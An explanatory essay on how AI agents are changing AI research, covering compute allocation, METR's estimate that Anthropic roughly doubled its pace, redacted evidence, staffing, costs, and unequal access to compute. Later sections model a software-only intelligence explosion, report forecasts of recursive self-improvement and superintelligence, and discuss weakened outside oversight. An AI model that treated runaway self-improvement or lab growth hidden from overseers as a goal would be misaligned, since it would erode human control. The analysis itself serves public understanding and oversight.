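Agents are another reason to divide chips unequally. A researcher who writes all her own code can prepare only a few experiments a week, so she soon runs out of good uses for extra chips. If agents write the code, she can use far more chips before her time becomes the limit.

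Suppose a researcher's output is *q* × *c*^β, where *q* is her skill, *c* is the compute she gets, and β (beta) is between 0 and 1. A low β means extra compute soon stops helping her much. The team produces the most when it gives each researcher compute in proportion to *q*^(1/(1−β)).

In a hypothetical team of ten, one researcher is twice as skilled as each of the others. If β is 0.5, doubling a researcher's compute raises her output by 41%, and the best researcher should get four times as much compute as each colleague, or 31% of the total. If agents raise β to 0.8, doubling a researcher's compute raises her output by 74%, and the best researcher should get 32 times as much as each colleague, or 78% of the total, even though her skill hasn't changed.

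| | β = 0.5 | β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Best researcher's share of compute | 31% | 78% |
| Team's gain over an equal division | 4% | 21% |

This gain depends on knowing who the best researcher is. If the team at β = 0.8 mistakenly gave 78% of its compute to one of the other nine researchers, it would produce about 24% less than if it had divided the compute equally. The manager would have to pick the right person a little more than half the time to break even. Picking correctly is difficult when research results are noisy, and a person who has never had many chips has had little chance to show what she could do with them.

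Agent use at OpenAI is already concentrated among a few people, but this doesn't prove that the company gives its best researchers more chips. Some of the heavy users may have jobs that suit agents well, such as monitoring training runs, and others may be less careful with tokens.

The need for supervision limits how far a lab can usefully concentrate its compute. The researcher with 78% of the compute would still have to decide what all her agents should do and which results to believe. If she can't keep up, β is lower than it looks, and her colleagues should get some of the chips back.

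## What agents have done to the pace of AI progress

Agents have clearly helped AI labs write more code and run more experiments. It is less clear whether models are improving faster as a result, because progress is harder to measure. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which has published figures on its employees' output and let outside researchers study its internal data.

### From more code to more research

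Daily code per engineer at Anthropic rose eightfold after four flat years. The rise began in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it, and steepened in 2026 as models worked alone for longer. This timing is a good reason to credit agents with most of the extra code.

Eight times the code doesn't mean eight times the research, because researchers also read, think and argue with colleagues. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, estimates the gain with the kind of production function that economists use for labour and compute. If agents help only with coding, then

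increase in research per person = (increase in code)^(share of time spent coding before agents)

With half of a researcher's time on coding, this gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times as much research per person.

The formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between coding and other work, but the answer barely changes with other values. It is 2.75 with an elasticity of 0.5 and 2.91 with an elasticity of 2. If coding and other work are hard to substitute for each other, researchers spend less time coding once it gets faster. To produce eight times the code, they would then need agents to make each hour of coding 23 times as productive, which would free a lot of time for other work. If the two substitute easily, researchers spend most of their day coding, so making each hour of it about five times as productive is enough.

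Kwa's estimate falls if the new code is worth less than the old. Agents probably help most with low-stakes code, which would lower the estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. Agents may also write more lines for the same job. In a METR experiment in early 2025, developers' finished changes were between 1.2 and 2.6 times as long when they could use AI. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold increase in code by a middle value of 1.83 leaves 4.4 times as much useful code and about twice as much research per person. People also use agents to build things they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand, such as a web page that draws all the tasks in a project. Kwa settles on about 2.5, but some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions.

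If each researcher got 2.5 times as much done, the lab as a whole would speed up by less than that, because its experiments still need chips. Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, in which research speed is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With compute unchanged, 2.5 times the labour makes research 1.7 times as fast, and doubling the speed takes 3.5 times the labour.

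### What researchers say about their own output

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower.

The meaning of "four times as much" isn't obvious. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers one straightforward interpretation, that Anthropic would do equally well without its AI tools if its technical staff could do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings, thinking and writing. The post calls a gain of that size very unlikely. An employee who finishes most of her code in a quarter of the time might still sincerely answer "four".

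People are also bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. Kwa recalls an earlier METR experiment in which open-source developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Inexperience with the tools explained part of that mistake, so Anthropic's employees may judge better. But METR (2026) reviewed a different staff survey, which Anthropic had used in a February risk report, and found that the results provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR criticised the small sample, the framing and the coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

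By October, self-reported speedups were much higher. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes informal Slack polls in which Anthropic's staff said, on average, that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence.

OpenAI's staff seemed to value agents far less, since the share of colleagues they would trade for them implied a gain of only 1.67 times. The two companies use different models, and respondents may have pictured different alternatives, but these differences don't look large enough to explain the gap between 1.67 and 12. People probably answer more cautiously when asked what they would give up than when asked how fast they feel.

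### Experiments and tests with a fixed goal

OpenAI tracks lines of code, the number of experiments run, and the capability of its models. The number of experiments is a more direct measure of progress than lines of code, but it also rises when researchers get more chips, as they did before OpenAI's record count in August 2026.

In one of its tests, Anthropic keeps the goal the same for every model. It gives Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The starting code evidently left a lot of room for improvement. A lab's main training code probably leaves much less, because good engineers have already worked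 on it for years.

Progress on public benchmarks also appears to have accelerated. Anthropic reports that the length of tasks models can complete has been doubling about every four months, whereas it previously doubled every seven months.

Agents may not have caused this acceleration. Epoch AI found it on three of four measures of capability, and separate trends for reasoning models and other models fit those three best. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, improved roughly two to three times as fast as the others. They arrived along with more reinforcement learning and inference compute. A new way of training models can therefore speed up progress even if people do all the research. To measure the effect of agents, a study would have to look at progress after reasoning models arrived and rule out other causes.

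### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough attempt so far to measure how much AI R&D has sped up. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the evaluators spent eleven weeks at the company, from mid-August to late October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse the data. The team saw scores for unreleased models but didn't ask to try the models.

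Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Well-specified tasks are ones that a program or a language model can grade.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines hundreds of benchmarks into one score for each of about 300 models. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, explains that the index puts models and benchmarks on a common scale of difficulty, so a model can be scored without results from every benchmark. To look for acceleration, the analyst fits two straight lines to the scores over time and divides the later slope by the earlier one. If scores rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and by 19 points a year afterwards, the ratio would be 1.9.

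| METR's analysis | Pace since October 2025 compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main benchmark estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgment, including unpublished evidence | about 2 times, possibly 1.3 or 3 |

By the main estimate, Anthropic made about two years of progress in one. The 95% interval understates the uncertainty because, as Brinsa points out, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or statistical assumptions. The index has no natural unit, so the size of a recent gain depends partly on how much harder the newest problems are than the old ones. Changing the assumption about how difficulty is distributed moves the estimate from as low as 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to as high as 2.9, and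 METR found that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower, at 1.4, when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do. A fairly slow period before late 2025 could also have inflated Anthropic's ratio, because METR compares the company with its own past.

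Including unreleased models makes a lasting change in pace more plausible. The public models alone could be explained by one jump when Mythos arrived and an otherwise unchanged trend. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the unreleased models don't fit that explanation, and notes that including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

### What Anthropic redacted

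Anthropic was allowed to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said it did so to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Bot Mutiny lists the missing material as intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic improvement, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

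Readers therefore have to trust METR on the points that matter most. METR disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. It also acknowledged that criticising redactions could lead companies to deny it access in future. Anthropic dropped a planned check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion on how the company divided compute between capabilities and safety.

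These are good reasons to be cautious, but the redactions don't obviously make the acceleration look larger. METR based its overall judgment partly on the redacted evidence, and that judgment is close to the main estimate it could publish.

### Anthropic's estimate of "below two"

In August 2026, while METR was working there, Anthropic published its own risk report. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic concluded AI had made its internal research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. In the private version, which was less definite, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two, according to Brinsa. It thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in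 the private version.

The public wording would have been just as accurate if the estimate had been 1.2. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR judged that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration. The company reaches it when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI's work on research is a plausible cause. The difference between a speedup of 1.97 times and one of 2 times hardly matters for the pace of research, but it matters under this policy. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently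 meet" it.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models as of July 15 were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report, notes that the company still rated this risk "low", but with less conviction than before, because its best task-based tests no longer had enough room to measure improvement.

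### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026. If the pace was 1.9 times its earlier rate, AI accounts for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase and would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times by itself. If the pace was 1.4 times its earlier rate, AI by itself would have raised it to only about 1.3 times.

The 80% is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff didn't agree on a figure either. METR thinks other factors probably played a large role in late 2025. One employee considered hiring the biggest cause of the speed-up. Another said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now tried far more ideas. Agents could produce better models this way, but outsiders can't tell how typical that employee's experience was.

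METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points instead to the compute used to test new ideas. If agents make researchers more productive, Anthropic has a strong reason to buy more of this compute for them. He argues that this brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%.

Greenblatt's formula shows how that can happen. If research labour and research compute both double relative to their earlier trends, research goes twice as fast. The extra labour alone would have made it only 46% faster, so it accounts for less than half of the gain. One could still credit AI with the rest by arguing that Anthropic bought the chips because its agents were so useful. But the distinction between labour and compute matters for regulation. Tadepalli points out that if compute accounts for much of the gain,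 a limit on research compute would slow progress a good deal.

The same issue affects estimates of how much faster researchers have become. Cotra works backwards from METR's doubling. Models improve through larger training runs and better algorithms, so if training runs grow no faster than before, algorithms have to improve at more than twice the old rate. Suppose training compute used to provide 40% of progress and algorithms 60%. To double the overall pace, algorithms must improve 2.67 times as fast, because 0.4 + 0.6 × 2.67 = 2. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, and experiment compute stays on its old trend, this takes 2.67², or about 7, times as much labour. Cotra's own range is 4 to 9 times, which she raises to perhaps 10 because faster progress uses up the easy ideas faster.

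Cotra defines a tenfold gain as every researcher getting ten days of work done in a day, which is worth much more than having ten times as many researchers. That is a lot to infer from the pace of benchmark scores. If experiment compute had also risen to 2.67 times its old trend, as Tadepalli's argument suggests it might, 2.67 times the labour would have been enough to explain that pace. This is close to the 2.5 that Kwa derived from code, though his data came from the spring and Anthropic has had stronger models since. Tadepalli's explanation seems more natural because it doesn't require such a large change in what each researcher gets done. To settle the matter, Anthropic would have to publish how its experiment compute has grown.

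### When better models speed up the next ones

Agents could keep accelerating AI progress. In a software-only intelligence explosion, better models would get more research labour out of the same chips, and the extra labour would produce even better models.

This feedback loop can speed up or fade, because each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last. Progress accelerates if research labour grows faster than the work needed for the next improvement.

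Suppose agents do all the research on a fixed number of chips, and their first doubling of software efficiency takes 12 months. The same chips can then run twice as many agents, which would finish the next doubling in 9 months if it takes 1.5 times as much work as the first, or in 18 months if it takes three times as much.

| Doubling of efficiency | Each takes 1.5 times the work of the last | Each takes 3 times the work of the last |
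|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 9 months | 18 months |
| Third | 6.8 months | 27 months |
| Fourth | 5.1 months | 40.5 months |
| All four | 2.7 years | 8.1 years |

In the faster case, each doubling takes so much less time than the last that infinitely many would fit into four years. That can't happen, so some other limit, such as the time training runs take, would have to stop it. In the slower case, the lab has eight times as many agents by the fourth doubling but still progresses more slowly than it did at the start.

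Economists express the condition in terms of returns to research effort, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time research effort doubles. The loop accelerates if the returns are above 1 and fades if they are below 1. The returns are about 1.7 in the faster case and 0.6 in the slower one. In the "stepping on toes" model, the returns are λ/β, so the loop accelerates only if λ is greater than β.

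Duplicated work can reverse the result. The table assumes that twice as many agents do twice as much useful work (λ = 1). If λ is 0.5, they do only 1.41 times as much. A doubling that needs 1.5 times the work then takes 12.7 months instead of 9, so progress slows slightly instead of speeding up.

The condition is also harder to meet while people still do part of the research. If people still choose the projects and check the results, and a doubling of efficiency therefore raises the lab's total research labour by only 30%, the next doubling must take less than 1.3 times as much work as the last. A shortage of experiments weakens the feedback loop further.

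Progress need not slow when the loop fades, because labs keep adding chips. Kwa calculates that tripling compute each year multiplies a lab's research input by about 1.6 a year, even if labour doesn't improve. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes a slower loop in which better models increase sales, and the extra revenue buys more compute. A lab could therefore keep accelerating while its budget grew quickly, and level off when it ran out of investors or electricity.

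METR's result can't show which kind of loop Anthropic has. METR fits one straight line to everything since October 2025, so its result would be much the same whether the pace rose once and stayed there or kept rising. Cotra gives a reason to think that even a steady doubled pace needs growing help from AI. At twice the speed, a lab faces two years' worth of added difficulty every year, while its human workforce grows at the old rate.

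*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no bottleneck that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding. METR also reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

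### Forecasts of acceleration

If the loop does accelerate, very large changes could follow quickly. Cotra argues that naively extrapolating compounding progress leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year. Mowshowitz thinks that full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away on a naive extrapolation, though he adds that the estimates could be wrong, bottlenecks could appear, or labs could choose to stop. He also quotes Benjamin Todd's projection, based on Anthropic's data on how much research Claude leads, that Claude will lead most of it by mid-2027 and do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

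The forecasters' best argument is that recent events have moved faster than more cautious predictions. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration either. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was worried enough in September to call on AI companies to slow down.

These forecasts are still much less certain than the measurement they start from. They depend on returns to research effort staying high as agents take over work that people do now, and a year of benchmark data is little evidence about whether they will. Todd's projection could also predict full automation too early, because it extends the rise in the share of work Claude leads, and that share can jump when many similar tasks cross the halfway mark together.

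In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, but they don't assume that this will lead to superintelligence. They expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what the models can do.

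A hospital might need two years to test a diagnostic system, retrain its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. If AI companies released new models every three months instead of every six, the hospital would have better models to choose from but wouldn't necessarily finish any sooner. This is partly true of research labs too, where a team has to change how it reviews work and chooses projects before it can make full use of a better agent.

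METR's findings don't contradict this view, because METR measured progress mainly on tasks that a program or a model can grade. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. Anthropic could be improving its models twice as fast on the tasks METR measured, but much less on research questions where nobody knows in advance what a good answer looks like.

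The disagreement depends largely on whether agents can improve AI research without becoming good at open-ended work. If most progress comes from many small, measurable gains, agents could keep improving AI inside a lab for a long time while hospitals and governments changed slowly. If progress also needs new goals and unusual ideas, people would continue to limit the pace in the lab too. Anthropic's test of research judgment gives some support to the second view, since its models rarely improved on a researcher who was already choosing well. But those models date from early 2026, and they were getting better at spotting detours.

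Revenue is one of the few measures outside benchmarks of what customers get from AI, but the growth of combined revenue can speed up even if no single company grows faster than before. Todd reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in 2026. OpenAI had been growing at three to four times a year and Anthropic at ten, so the total grew faster as Anthropic became a larger part of it.

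## Jobs, pay and access to research

So far, the labs that run the most agents are still hiring, though they would be among the first to stop if agents were simply taking researchers' places. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026. In late 2023, The Information put its staff at 300, up from 85 at the start of that year. Staff numbers have grown about 18-fold since then, or 2.8-fold a year, and the later growth came while Claude was taking over most of the company's coding.

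OpenAI had 770 employees in late 2023, up from 375 that February. Its current total is less certain, but FirstIn's *OpenAI hiring trends*, a tracker of company job boards, counted 749 open roles across 33 teams on August 21, 2026. Some were for software engineers in data and infrastructure, work that agents already do a lot of. Listings are a poor guide to actual hires, though, and a few of these had been open for more than two years. Google DeepMind's headcount is harder to track because its parent, Alphabet, reports one staff total for all its businesses.

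Compute has grown faster than staff. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic's compute spending nearly quadrupled between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, and that the company's filing lists $417 billion of future compute and infrastructure leases. Those leases come to about $79 million per current employee.

Anthropic's hiring may have slowed in the summer. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) gives its personnel costs as $3.15 billion for the first half of the year, or just under $1.6 billion a quarter. *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) covers the third quarter, when they were only about 8% higher. You's estimate of nearly $10 billion for compute, by contrast, is more than double the earlier quarterly average. A sales-advice page, ontargetish's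 *Anthropic hits $965B valuation in 5 years, $9.4M revenue per employee*, put the staff at about 5,000 around the middle of the year, which would mean growth of roughly 6% by September. The evidence is thin, because the 5,000 is a round number from a weak source and the accounting cost of employees' shares can change a lot without anyone joining or leaving.

Continued hiring doesn't rule out the possibility that agents are replacing headcount. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about 14 times that of a year earlier, and without agents the company might have needed far more people to keep up.

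### When agents create research jobs and when they remove them

The number of researchers a lab employs depends on its research budget and on how much of that budget goes to people:

researchers = research budget × share spent on researchers ÷ yearly cost of a researcher

Agents lower the share of a lab's budget that goes to staff. They may also raise the total budget, because a lab that gets more research for its money has a reason to spend more.

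Suppose a lab has 100 researchers who each cost $2,000 per working day, and a typical project takes one of them ten days. Agents then take over six days of that work for $1,000 of tokens. The project now costs $9,000 instead of $20,000, including $8,000 for the researcher. On the same budget, the lab needs only 89 researchers to run more than twice as many projects. If the lab increases its research budget by 50% because projects cost less, it needs 133 researchers.

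Later, better agents do nine of the ten days for $3,000.

| | Cost per project | Researchers on the same budget | Researchers if the budget grows by 50% | Budget growth needed to keep 100 researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | $20,000 | 100 | 150 | none |
| Agents do six of ten days | $9,000 | 89 | 133 | 12.5% |
| Agents do nine of ten days | $5,000 | 40 | 60 | 150% |

The same lab could therefore hire more researchers because of one generation of agents and dismiss many of them because of the next.

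The cost of experiments makes this worse for researchers. If every project also needs $20,000 of experiment compute, research gets only 28% cheaper when agents take over the first six days, and a lab with a fixed total budget would need 55 researchers instead of 89. Most of the money saved on staff would go to compute for extra experiments.

Reviewing is currently one of the tasks still done by people. Franzen reports that Anthropic warns investors that human reviewers may be unable to keep up with autonomous systems. A lab with that problem has good reason to hire people who can judge an agent's work. But Claude already checks code at Anthropic, so these jobs may not last.

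### Junior researchers and engineers

Agents first took over the kind of fully specified task that Anthropic usually gives new employees, so a manager may decide not to hire a junior engineer. If every lab made the same choice, years later there would be a shortage of senior people who know from experience why experiments go wrong.

Salaries do not yet suggest that junior researchers have lost their value. In April 2026, Epoch AI estimated that junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earned around $350,000 a year. Those at the Chinese lab DeepSeek earned $100,000 to $200,000, or about half as much after adjusting for living costs. The American labs would be unlikely to pay this much for work that agents did equally well. However, they may be paying high salaries to fewer recruits, and only hiring figures by level of experience would show this.

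Outside the labs, some chief executives have justified mass layoffs by saying that AI makes their companies more efficient, according to 404 Media's *Startups Brag They Spend More Money on AI Than Human Employees*. Companies that want to cut costs for other reasons can give the same explanation, so it is hard to count the layoffs caused by AI. Jobs that startups never create because they use AI instead are even harder to count, since there are no layoffs to record.

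### Pay and the compute that comes with a job

Anthropic's employees cost it an average of $106,920 a month each in the third quarter, or about $1.3 million a year. The figure includes shares and covers all employees, not only researchers. Agents look cheaper against this figure than they did against a junior salary. At API prices, the median OpenAI researcher's agents cost about $600,000 a year in October, less than half of what Anthropic spends on an average employee. For the top tenth of OpenAI's researchers, the agents cost at least 4.5 times Anthropic's average cost per employee.

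A growing supply of compute can make good researchers more valuable even while agents do more of the work. Anthropic spent nearly $1.9 million on compute per employee in the third quarter, compared with $320,000 on pay. If an employee's decisions made that compute 17% more productive, the gain would cover her pay. With twice as much compute per employee, a gain of 8.5% would be enough. These numbers are only illustrative, because much of Anthropic's compute serves customers, but they help explain why companies compete so hard for people who can decide what a large cluster should run.

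Employers that win the competition for researchers can still lose them, a risk they don't face when they buy chips. Kabir notes that a researcher whom Meta had recruited with a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion left in September after one year.

Compute can also attract researchers to a job. Someone choosing between two labs might reasonably prefer the one with a lower salary and $600,000 of tokens a year, because she could get far more done there, though she would still need enough salary to live on. She would also need to check the terms of any token budget in the job offer. A budget fixed in dollars could become inadequate within months if her colleagues' use kept doubling. If it didn't cover experiments, her agent might write code and then wait a week for chips to run it.

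### Companies that spend more on AI than on staff

A few startups boast about their AI bills. Swan AI, which makes a coding agent and has four staff, spent $113,000 in one month, and its chief executive wrote that he had "never been more proud of an invoice". That is about $28,000 per person, a little over half of the median OpenAI researcher's usage in October, valued at API prices. The founder of another startup, the General Intelligence Company, said in a talk that his company spent more on tokens than on salaries on some days, and that it had spent $4,000 on tokens that day.

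It is much less clear what these companies get for the money. Swan AI's goal is $10 million of annual recurring revenue with fewer than ten people. It could easily afford its AI bill of about $1.4 million a year at that level, but at $1 million the bill would exceed its revenue. A co-founder of Fundable AI, which processes loan documents, said the work would normally take a team of 15, but he gave no figures for costs or mistakes.

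The most impressive result comes from Medvi, a telehealth company that sells GLP-1 drugs, which people take mostly for diabetes and weight loss. It has two employees and seven contractors and was on track for $1.8 billion of revenue in a year, according to a New York Times report that 404 Media cites. Medvi built much of its business with AI, but its revenue presumably also depends on the work of doctors, pharmacies and drug makers who don't appear in its headcount. Regulators are also scrutinizing its practices.

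404 Media doubts that such spending is sustainable, partly because AI companies sell their models below cost. That argument is weaker now that Anthropic's revenue exceeds its whole compute bill. The better objection is that none of these startups has compared its results with those of a similar company that hired people instead.

### What labs and universities lose without chips

Suppose a small lab has as many researchers as a large rival but only a tenth of its chips. Under Greenblatt's formula for research speed, labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, the small lab works at 35% of its rival's speed if people do all the research. It can catch up by employing 6.6 times as many researchers. That would be expensive, but a country with good universities and few chips might manage it.

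If agents did all the research, the small lab's labour would also depend on its chips. It would have a tenth of its rival's labour and a tenth of its experiments, so it would work at a tenth of the speed. Hiring would help only if people could do something that agents couldn't.

Academics already feel the difference in budgets. The median OpenAI researcher's agents used about $50,000 a month in October. In *Where is the acceleration of science?* (2026), the economist James Brand reports that he easily used up a $200-a-month Codex subscription, and guesses that the same tokens would have cost more than $1,000 at API prices. He thought that developing new science would take at least ten times as many tokens. At API prices, that would cost about $120,000 a year, or $1.2 million for a group of ten, with no guarantee of a discovery.

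Outsiders face obstacles besides money. Mink points out in *OpenAI’s research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage* that a lab can use its best model before anyone else and learn how to organise work around it. By the time outsiders get access, the lab's researchers already know which tasks to delegate and when to step in. Agents also need monitoring, which OpenAI estimated takes roughly 20% as much compute as the agents themselves use, so a small lab with 100 chips for agents would need about 20 more. Mink acknowledges that nobody has measured how large a lead any of this gives OpenAI.

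### Copying, distillation and cheaper models

The usual reply to concerns about unequal access to compute is that ideas spread and prices fall. A university can benefit from agents without beating OpenAI, and a biologist using last year's model at a tenth of the price may get more done than before. Epoch AI examined three ways a lab that does want to compete could make up for having a tenth of a larger lab's compute. Each helps it catch up only to the extent that it saves more compute for the smaller lab than for the larger one.

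A smaller lab could invent better methods. A shortage of chips gives it a reason to try risky ideas that might save compute, and DeepSeek has produced several good ones. But testing ideas takes chips too, and larger labs can pay more for talented people. Some inventions also save more compute in larger training runs, which favours labs that can afford those runs. OpenAI and Google, which both have a lot of compute, developed modern language models and reasoning models.

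Copying a method is quicker than developing it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, several labs released their own within months, sometimes using several times less training compute. But even a lab that understood a rival's method on the day of release would have to train its own model, and the rival would keep improving in the meantime. Large labs can also copy small ones, especially those that publish their models.

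Epoch AI considers distillation, where a lab trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one, the most promising of the three. DeepSeek used its R1 model to train smaller models this way. One with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition, close to R1's 79.8%, but one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%. The method doesn't take much data. About 4 billion tokens were enough to distil R1, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude.

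Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation narrows a tenfold gap in compute severalfold but doesn't close it. If distillation made a lab's compute three times as effective, the lab would still be behind by a factor of 3.3. The lab would also depend on its rivals, who could refuse to sell access to their best models. And a distilled model may do well on the tests its makers had in mind but worse on everything else.

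Agents could widen the gap again. In April 2026, Epoch AI thought that the help labs got from their own models was "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", though it expected this help to matter more within a few years. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast by October, which suggests that this is happening sooner, at least on tasks that are easy to grade.

American export controls also limit which chips Chinese labs can buy. Tang Jie of Z.ai has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. Renting chips abroad was one way around the controls, but since November 19, 2026 a US rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

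### Research outside the AI labs

If agents had spread widely through science, the number of new papers might have risen sharply. Brand looked for such a rise in about 20 years of records from arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, often before publication. In June 2026 he reported that the number of new papers in its main AI category had more than quadrupled in recent years, while growth in most other fields had sped up only slightly, if at all. Many of the extra papers were about language models, so AI's clearest effect on open research was as a subject of study.

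The papers themselves hadn't changed much. Authors who had posted before 2020 were putting their names on more papers each year, but when Brand divided the credit for each paper among its authors, their output was roughly flat. Papers in mathematics and related fields contained no more theorems than before. Brand also had a language model check 4,800 proofs, expecting to find fewer mistakes now that authors could do the same. But the error rate had, if anything, risen in 2025, and some of the mistakes were simple algebra. Many mathematicians apparently weren't asking a model to check their work, even though this would have cost very little.

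Software shows a similar pattern. Brand cites a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI use multiplied the lines of code people wrote by more than ten but had a much smaller effect on how many finished versions they released.

Brand's explanations include the price of frontier models, the limited attention of researchers who have to understand what a model has done, and physical experiments that AI can't speed up. He is sceptical that private labs have received most of the gains, but he can't rule it out from his data, because labs don't post most of their work. Paper counts also don't measure improvements in quality, and a paper from early 2026 may describe work that began a year earlier with much weaker agents. The Navier–Stokes proof came later and used around 10,000 agents at OpenAI, a scale that raises concerns about access.

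### Oversight when a lab can grow without hiring

A lab that wanted to do twice as much research used to need more people, and outsiders could usually see it recruiting them. Between mid-August and October, the running time of OpenAI's agents rose by roughly 2.6 agent-workdays per researcher per day. If each agent-workday is worth about 12% of a human workday, as the company's staff survey implied, such an increase would give a lab with 1,000 researchers the equivalent of about 300 more in two months, without it advertising any jobs. The 12% figure is very rough, but even a third of that gain would be a large expansion for outsiders to miss.

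Financial filings help only a little, because they don't list the compute that agents use, and private companies don't have to file at all.

Employees are also an informal check on what a lab does, because a lab that depends on its researchers has to take their objections seriously. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned investors staff might leave if they came to think it was neglecting its safety mission. If a lab could replace most of its researchers with agents, it would have less reason to listen to objections, and fewer people would know what was going on inside.

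In its September report, OpenAI wrote that it and other companies "should be required to publicly track our progress toward RSI" (recursive self-improvement). It argues that information about particular risks and incidents isn't enough, because people also need to know how AI is driving research inside the labs to have a say in it. OpenAI plans to keep publishing such figures even if it isn't required to, while protecting its security and proprietary information.

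A lab that publishes reports voluntarily may help its competitors, but if every lab had to publish, none would fall behind by being open. Anthropic takes a similar position on slowing down. According to Mowshowitz, it will accept embedded evaluators even if other labs do not, but thinks other measures have to apply across the industry.

A legal duty to publish figures on AI-led research would still leave companies assessing themselves unless somebody else wrote the definitions. When OpenAI announced its automated research intern, Gear Live (2026) observed that the company had "set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements, and published the grade." If a high figure could bring restrictions, labs would also have a new reason to choose definitions that lower it. For example, a lab might classify some of its agents' work as product testing.

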